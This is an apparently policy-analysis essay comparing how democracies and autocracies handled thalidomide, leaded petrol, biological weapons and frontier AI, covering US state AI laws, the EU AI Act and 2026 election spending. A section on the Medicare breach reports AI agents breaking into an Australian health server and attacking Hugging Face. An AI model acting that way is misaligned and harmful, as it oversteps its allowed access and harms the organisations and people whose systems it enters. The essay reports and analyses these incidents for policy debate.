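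In September 1960, the manufacturer Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The law required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they could begin selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked there for about a month. She found the evidence weak and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days started again each time the company resubmitted it.

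*Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes the FDA's refusal to reports that thalidomide damaged nerves in adults. Kelsey reasoned that such a drug might also harm a fetus, and she asked the company, Richardson-Merrell, for proof that it didn't. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her, and it withdrew the application in March 1962. But it had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it described as clinical trials, and the FDA later learned of 17 affected children in the country.

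East Germany never approved thalidomide either. A central committee of medical experts reviewed new drugs, and the state controlled production and imports. Historians know much less about the committee's reasoning than about Kelsey's, and a shortage of hard currency for Western medicines may also have played a part. Whatever the reasons, East Germans largely escaped the disaster that struck neighbouring, democratic West Germany.

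Companies also sold thalidomide in Spain, which was a dictatorship under Francisco Franco. His government did little to publicise the danger, and the Spanish state didn't offer official compensation until 2010. The two democracies therefore had opposite outcomes, as did the two dictatorships. In both the United States and East Germany, experts could stop a drug before anyone sold it. Four countries don't prove that this power made the difference, but elections alone clearly weren't enough to keep thalidomide off the market. Many other democracies allowed it, including Britain, Canada, Australia and Sweden.

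But expert review has political origins. Congress gave the FDA its power over new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans. A defender of the claim can therefore argue that democratic accountability protected Americans in 1960 through a law that an earlier scandal produced. Scandal led to a stronger law again in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation had been losing ground to industry opposition until the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July. By October, Congress had strengthened and passed the bill, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

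A critic can point to West Germany, where far more children were harmed and voters knew it, but parliament didn't pass a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until 1976. Elections and newspapers can lead to expert review after a disaster, but not reliably or quickly.

India benefited from publicity in other countries. Its health ministry quietly listed thalidomide as a poison in July 1962, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*, and in August a deputy minister told parliament that the government had cancelled an importer's licence because of foreign reports. Indian newspapers informed the public only after the ministry had acted. Any government, elected or not, could have acted on the same reports.

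### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops petrol engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Kovarik (2005) traces in *ETHYL* how the companies behind it kept it on the market for decades. General Motors (GM) had discovered the additive's use in engines, and scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere warned the company that the additive was dangerous. The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research at GM, replied that the company had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

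In October 1924, workers who made the lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and had to be restrained. Five died within about a week. Newspapers around the world put the deaths on their front pages, and officials in New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. So far, accountability was working much as its supporters would expect, with reporters exposing the hazard and local governments able to act without waiting for Washington.

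The companies then won the argument nationally. The US Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust fumes on animals under a contract that gave GM control over the results and when they were released, and the bureau announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. At a federal conference in May 1925, the companies insisted that no substitute existed. But GM had studied alcohol as an additive for years, and Midgley had called it the fuel of the future in an internal memo. The conference's organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but they decided this was outside its remit and closed it after one day.

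A committee of six medical experts had only months to study leaded petrol. It relied partly on a test by Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, which suggested that most of the lead stayed inside the engine. In January 1926, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might create new dangers and that the investigation must continue. The investigation then lapsed for about 40 years, and nearly all American petrol soon contained lead.

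For most of that time, the main authority on the health effects was Robert Kehoe, a university professor and Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe taught that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults. Industry paid for most of the research, so regulators had few independent experts to consult. This kind of capture leaves formal institutions in place, so Congress, the courts and the press could all have reopened the question, but they had little evidence to work with.

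The challenge came from outside the field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory while trying to measure the age of the Earth. In 1965, he argued that the northern hemisphere's air contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called Patterson woefully ignorant, but recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee the following year. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job because trustees with ties to the oil industry pressured his dean. But he found other backers, and later work on ice and ocean sediments confirmed his findings.

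Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues then studied lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse at school, even after allowing for social background. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a second investigation in 1991. Both investigations cleared him. In a country with several funders, universities and journals, a company could make a critic's life miserable but couldn't silence him completely.

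The phase-out finally began because of smog, not concern about children's health. Public pressure over smog led Congress to pass the Clean Air Act in 1970, and carmakers planned to meet its limits with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed lead-free petrol. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol in stages. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw out the rules the next year. In 1976, the full court restored them, holding that the law was precautionary and didn't require proof of actual harm.

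By 1986, refiners had cut the lead in American petrol by more than 98%. The last sales of leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles ended in January 1996, 72 years after the deaths in New Jersey, under a law that EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives* put into effect. Over roughly twenty years, the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre.

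The Soviet Union moved much earlier to keep leaded petrol out of its main cities. According to Danilov's *Fuel Additives as a Solution to Chemmotological Problems* (2014), the army used tetraethyl lead from 1936, but the government approved it for general sale only in 1956, and even then barred leaded petrol from Moscow, Leningrad, the capitals of the Soviet republics, resorts and the Far North. *Fuel quality*, an online guide to Russian fuel rules, dates the restrictions in the biggest cities and resorts to the mid-1980s. The earlier date is more convincing because Danilov worked at Russia's oil-refining institute and links the restrictions to a specific decision, and because other historical research also gives 1956. The 1980s rules may have renewed or extended the restrictions.

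This decision banned leaded petrol in the cities but also opened the rest of the country to it. The motive is unclear, though Soviet research on low exposures to lead may have influenced it. Petrol sellers couldn't sue the government or pay scientists to dispute the risk. The Soviet Union also had far fewer private cars than the United States, so keeping lead out of the cities cost less.

Thomas and Orlova (2001), in *Soviet and Post-Soviet Environmental Management*, judge that the Soviet restrictions on leaded gasoline appear to have been effective, but note that reliable environmental data are lacking. We therefore know much more about how long Americans breathed lead than about how well the Soviet rules protected people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, regional governments and the petroleum industry led the phase-out, sometimes in defiance of federal policy. Russian production of leaded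 gasoline ended in 2002, six years after the last American sales for ordinary road use.

This history is the hardest of the four for defenders of democracy to explain. Their best answer is that independent science and public pressure eventually removed lead from petrol across an entire country, whereas Soviet citizens outside the favoured places could not demand the same protection. They can also cite Japan, the first country to ban leaded petrol (Library of Congress, 2022). Press reports of lead pollution there in 1970 created strong public pressure for change. A critic would say that the half-century delay before the first federal limits shows how easily an industry can use a democracy's courts and respect for expertise against it. The critic would add that a one-party state protected millions of city residents with a single order. But that order depended on officials choosing to protect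 people, and the same government hid the Kyshtym explosion a year later.

### Biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union both built large biological weapons programmes during the Cold War, and democratic control of the American one was weak. It had begun in secret during the Second World War. The Army later ran tests over American cities with microbes it considered harmless, and residents didn't learn of the tests until the 1970s.

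By the late 1960s, secrecy was breaking down. In 1968, thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Journalists investigated, and Congress held hearings and restricted open-air testing. Scientists outside the government, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that biological weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons and might tempt poorer states to copy them. President Nixon ordered a review, and on 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence.

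The United States then destroyed its stocks and joined Britain and the Soviet Union in promoting the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The treaty bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Anyone checking whether a government was complying had to rely on spies, defectors and the government's own citizens.

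The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its secret programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some Soviet officials reportedly believed that the Americans were cheating too. Soviet legislators could not check what the laboratories were doing, and newspapers could not report it.

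In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and autopsy notes. Soviet officials repeated the meat story to American scientists as late as 1988, and several of the scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and was now Russia's elected president, admitted the military's responsibility. Meselson and other researchers then visited the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the facility on a single day.

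The cover-up lasted 13 years and probably put people at risk while they could still be treated. If doctors had known that patients had inhaled anthrax rather than eaten bad meat, they could have looked for the right illness sooner. The cover-up also protected the weapons programme, because an honest explanation would have exposed a violation of a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to create.

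The CIA also disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of toxins that it should have destroyed. A Senate committee revealed this at public hearings in 1975, about five years after the order. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, but the episode shows that when an American agency secretly ignored its instructions, legislators could demand an explanation and officials had to give one on television.

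A defender of the claim would call this the clearest of the four cases. Public criticism helped to end the American programme, and its absence let the Soviet one grow for two decades after the government had promised to stop. A critic would question how much democracy had to do with Nixon's choice. He made it largely alone, without needing a vote in Congress, and it did not decide any election. His advisers also had a strategic reason to favour it, because a nuclear power gave up little by renouncing weapons of doubtful military value. An autocrat could have made the same calculation. On this view, the more persuasive evidence for democracy is that elected officials and reporters could later check whether the American government had kept its word.

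Even that protection has limits. The early American programme stayed largely hidden for 25 years despite regular elections, because few people outside the military knew enough to ask about it. After 1992, Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders still can't be sure how completely the old programme ended.

The table sets the outcomes for the four technologies side by side.

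| Technology | Democracies | Autocracies | Mechanisms that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Public warnings within hours or days; Windscale's full inquiry report secret until 1988 | Kyshtym hidden for almost 32 years; Chernobyl announced after more than two days | Free reporting sped up warnings; secrecy and capture kept known hazards from being fixed |
| Thalidomide | Blocked in the United States; about 5,000 children harmed in West Germany | Not approved in East Germany; sold in Spain | Expert review before sale |
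| Leaded petrol | American sales from 1923, federal limits from the 1970s, road ban in 1996 | Barred from major Soviet cities in 1956 but allowed elsewhere | Industry control of research delayed action; independent scientists and public pressure revived it |
| Biological weapons | Renounced by the United States in 1969 | Secret Soviet programme after the 1972 treaty; at least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk | Press and legislative scrutiny, which the Soviet Union lacked |

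## What elected governments have done about frontier AI

AI models change while legislators are debating them, which was not a problem with leaded petrol. The petrol additive on sale in 1970 was the same chemical that had poisoned workers in 1924, so a slowly drafted law would still have fitted the product. Elected governments have still passed several laws on frontier AI, and in 2026 they had to respond when AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other people's computers.

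### Whether legislation can keep up

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that legislation moves too slowly for AI. Over the previous four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He accepts that governments often have good reason to be slow, because their powers are grave, but he thinks even those that have begun to act are at least a year behind.

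A rough calculation shows how much a year matters. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by a British government institute that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. On software tasks set by METR, an American research non-profit, that length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the calculation includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend continues,

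growth in task length = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between the signing of a law and its taking effect a year later. Models that could manage two-hour tasks at signing would be succeeded by models that could manage sixteen-hour tasks when the law began to apply. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025, and it takes effect about a year later, on 1 January 2027.

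The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's own estimates for cybersecurity tasks were slower.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 202 times |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |

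AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast. Only six of its cybersecurity tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so its tests can no longer measure those models well. A model that can do tasks eight times as long also isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, because it may gain a dangerous ability after a small improvement or improve a great deal without gaining one.

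How much the delay matters also depends on what the law requires. A law that lists specific tests may be out of date before it takes effect. Amodei says this has happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, and he thinks requirements that matter very little could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work. A law that tells companies to publish and follow a safety plan stays current longer because each company can revise its plan when its models change, but it also lets the company decide how strict the plan is.

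A legislature can get around this by setting the goal and the penalties once and letting a regulator update the tests. If the regulator revised them every three months, task length would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 between revisions, even at the fastest rate in the table.

Amodei proposes a system of this kind, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These testers could be government officials or private organizations that the government licenses and inspects. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

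This would require companies to get approval before selling AI, which they can now sell until someone bans it. Once approval is required, additional vetoes should make dangerous releases less likely, as in the earlier model of reviewers. The requirement would also give officials great power over a few companies, so Amodei wants to limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has its own interest in the requirement because it already tests its models extensively and would have less to change than some of its rivals.

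Delegation would still require the slow first step of Congress creating the regulator. Regulators can also be slow or captured, as Japan's nuclear inspectors were. Voters can't remove a regulator directly, so they depend on elected politicians to notice when it fails.

### How California's bill changed

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

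Wiener had already made large concessions. That August, after Anthropic asked for changes, he removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Amodei says he had mixed feelings. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that regulation of this kind should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

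Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and some outside checking. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

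| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Kept for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Kept |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Kept |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
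| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Dropped |
| Annual outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Checks by cloud companies on customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | Required | Dropped |
| Changes to the definition of a covered model | A state agency could make them from 2027 | An agency can only recommend them to the legislature |
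| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The compromise, SB 53, kept most of the rules that help outsiders find out what a developer is doing but dropped those that could stop the developer. It also cut the penalties. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan.

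SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in one way, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. But it didn't resolve Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that a dangerous smaller model could fall outside the law. SB 53 also covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations.

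It is hard to say whether Californians are safer with SB 53 than they would have been with SB 1047. Amodei thinks transparency was the right choice at the time, because in 2024 nobody knew which tests would reveal the real dangers. The best reply is that SB 1047 would have required reasonable care and an annual audit, not specific tests. Auditors would have started work in 2026, just before OpenAI's agents began breaking into other organizations' systems. They might not have noticed anything, but they could have seen company records that no outsider could see under SB 53.

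### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's bill followed much the same path in less time. In June 2025, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee the developers. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic supported it and the laws in California and New York, and Amodei describes all three as transparency legislation.

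In both California and New York, the governor could veto the whole bill and got weaker duties for companies in return for signing it. The public didn't necessarily gain, because the concessions mostly favoured the companies and the governors didn't add stronger protections in their place.

The European Union (EU) went further but took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups, but binding rules survived in a reduced form. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission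 can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model. It could first use these powers in August 2026.

In July 2026, the EU postponed another part of the act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The first date is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act. The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so legislators can move faster when a harm is easy to recognise and few companies will defend the practice.

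The postponement also illustrates a risk of delegating technical details to experts, which saves time only if they have the staff and authority to finish. The act left many of these details to European standards bodies, which were supposed to write standards while companies prepared. The standards weren't ready in time, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for the delay.

### Who may regulate in the United States

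Most American laws on frontier AI come from the states, and the industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous.

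The White House has also intervened directly in the states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was unfixable and that it was categorically opposed to it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill then died in the Senate. The president has no formal say over a state bill, so counting a constitution's veto points can underestimate how many people can stop a law. Utah's Republican voters didn't seem to hold the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary.

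In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a compromise bill that would pair federal rules with a three-year freeze on state ones, Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In an open letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. Fiefia, who signed it, later told a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the fastest rate in the table above, task length would grow more than 500-fold during the freeze.

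Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could no longer impose new duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

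In November, after the Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan changed the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte hasn't accepted her changes and that she may go ahead without him. Some of the case for a single national standard is about conflicting state requirements rather than weaker rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, points out that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. Smaller companies may find it hardest to comply with such rules.

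Veto points have therefore protected state laws as well as obstructing federal ones. The industry can stop a federal safety bill with one blocking vote, but it needs both chambers of Congress and the president to abolish laws that states have already passed, and so far it has failed to do that.

The federal government's main agreement with the developers is a voluntary White House accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An accord can take effect at once, which addresses the complaint about speed. But no court can enforce this one, so a company that breaks its promises risks little more than damage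 to its reputation.

### Lobbying, campaign money and voters

AI companies began to spend heavily on politics as these bills appeared. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Trade groups also lobby in the states. One of them, CCIA, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much AI will raise productivity.

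Much larger sums went into the American elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports spending by the two main AI networks. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

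Leading the Future saw 41 of its 48 candidates win, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and combined AI money with the cryptocurrency industry's. Candidates backed by the two industries lost nine of the twelve such races that had a declared winner when she wrote.

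Heavy spending hasn't always won individual races, either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June, although Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future contributed $8 million to defeating him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, despite $4.8 million of support from a group close to Leading the Future.

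Money may have more influence before an election than during one. A legislator who sees $8 million go into a single primary has a reason to avoid writing a bill like Bores's, and no election result would reveal that choice. The industry seems to have found public opinion harder to move than it expected. According to an Intercept analysis reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then mostly withdrew, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general-election races.

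Public opinion has turned against AI. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of American voters said AI will do society more harm than good. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure probably overstates how much voters care about AI safety, because the question combined AI with data centres. HR NEWS also notes that earlier polls had found AI well down the list of issues that decide people's votes.

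Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, whose noise, water use and effect on electricity bills they can notice for themselves. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic worries about AI. This voting pattern also resembles Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters rewarded disaster relief they had received but not protection they couldn't see. Candidates can win votes by opposing a data centre, but it isn't clear that they can do so by improving how developers test their models for dangerous abilities.

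The election still changed who can pass a law. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 and 67 votes if everyone voted, so any contested AI law will need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support. Some measures have that support. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to help draft bills and assess what went wrong when AI systems fail.

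### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from government documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server behind a Medicare statistics website. It read parts of the program's files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

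Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI learned of it only because it was reviewing old records after another breach in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed that attack within days, and OpenAI then began searching billions of earlier test and training runs for similar behaviour.

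| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the Medicare files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | News reports say the government has launched an urgent review | 98 |
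| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | 145 |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages | 158 |

OpenAI told the Australian government nothing about the breach for about the first three quarters of the 110 days before the parliamentary hearing, though it knew about it for at least 29 of those days. It then wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Officials took another week to tell the prime minister's office. A parliamentary committee questioned the company less than two weeks after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public, but Parliament had nothing to act on until OpenAI chose to notify the government.

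At the hearing in Sydney, Kwon apologised for OpenAI's response. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first but had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. The agents had opened data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

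Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting of such incidents. Two years earlier, he had signed the company's letter against SB 1047, which would have made developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. In that letter, OpenAI objected to state-level regulation as such, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But it's reasonable to think that public embarrassment in an important market had made the company more willing to accept rules.

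Australia found out most of what had happened, but OpenAI faced few consequences. Senator Fatima Payman's request made the documents public. They embarrassed officials as well as OpenAI, because they show government staff worrying that the company might announce the breach before the staff were ready. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend the hearing. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent's actions broke no existing law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The company isn't expected to face any penalty.

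The Australian government plans compulsory safety standards, independent tests of models, rapid disclosure of incidents and a regulator that can impose large fines, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. None of this is in force, and the government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027. The review recommendations it has accepted include considering deadlines for reporting but set no rule or starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

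The Hugging Face breach also led to inquiries in the United States. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published reports on it in August alongside OpenAI's own, and Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The two breaches reached the public at very different speeds, mainly because Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the intruders itself, while the Australian agency was running an older data portal and did not know it had been breached.

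### Acting before harm and after it

Before the incidents of 2026, elected governments had mostly required developers to describe their precautions. None of the three American state laws lets an official stop a release. The EU has that power over general-purpose models, but could not use it until weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators in California and New York had the votes for stronger rules, but their governors weren't willing to sign them.

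After the incidents, politicians and companies accepted ideas they had recently resisted, much as American drug law grew stronger after scandals. Australia decided to create a regulator, and Trahan expanded the incident reports required by the FRONTIER Act. Members of Congress proposed bills to make developers liable for break-ins by their agents and to require a way to shut models down, one of the duties California had dropped. As of December 2026, however, most of the new measures are still proposals.

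Waiting for harm is a reasonable strategy if the first accidents are small and people hear about them. The Medicare breach was small, and Albanese called it minor, but it gave Australia a warning about what a more capable agent could do to a more important target. However, people heard about it only through the developer. A government that relies on learning from accidents therefore needs reporting rules before they happen.

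The existing reporting rules may not cover the most useful cases. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign health database and hurts nobody probably doesn't qualify. Airlines and nuclear plants report near misses, and the Australian review proposes something similar for AI agents that misbehave.

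Such a rule works only if developers look for incidents and report them. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records, and a company that feared heavy fines might search less thoroughly. Australia therefore expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. That would make it easier to find out what went wrong, but some developers would face lighter penalties for their incidents.

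## What China's government has done about AI

China is the most useful test of the claim that democracies produce safer technology, because its AI developers are closer to the frontier than those of any other autocracy. Its government has also gone further than any American state by requiring companies, since August 2023, to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Expert approval before sale kept thalidomide out of both the United States and East Germany. Whether prior approval works for AI depends on what officials look for, and Chinese officials have mostly looked for politically unacceptable content.

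### Five sets of rules

China has no comprehensive AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues separate rules for each kind of product, usually together with other ministries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the CAC as directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department, which helps explain the CAC's priorities.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which select the posts, videos or products people see, took effect on 1 March 2022. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), companies must file with the CAC any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilize people. They must also let users turn off personalized recommendations. That option protects consumers, but the test for who must file is political. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

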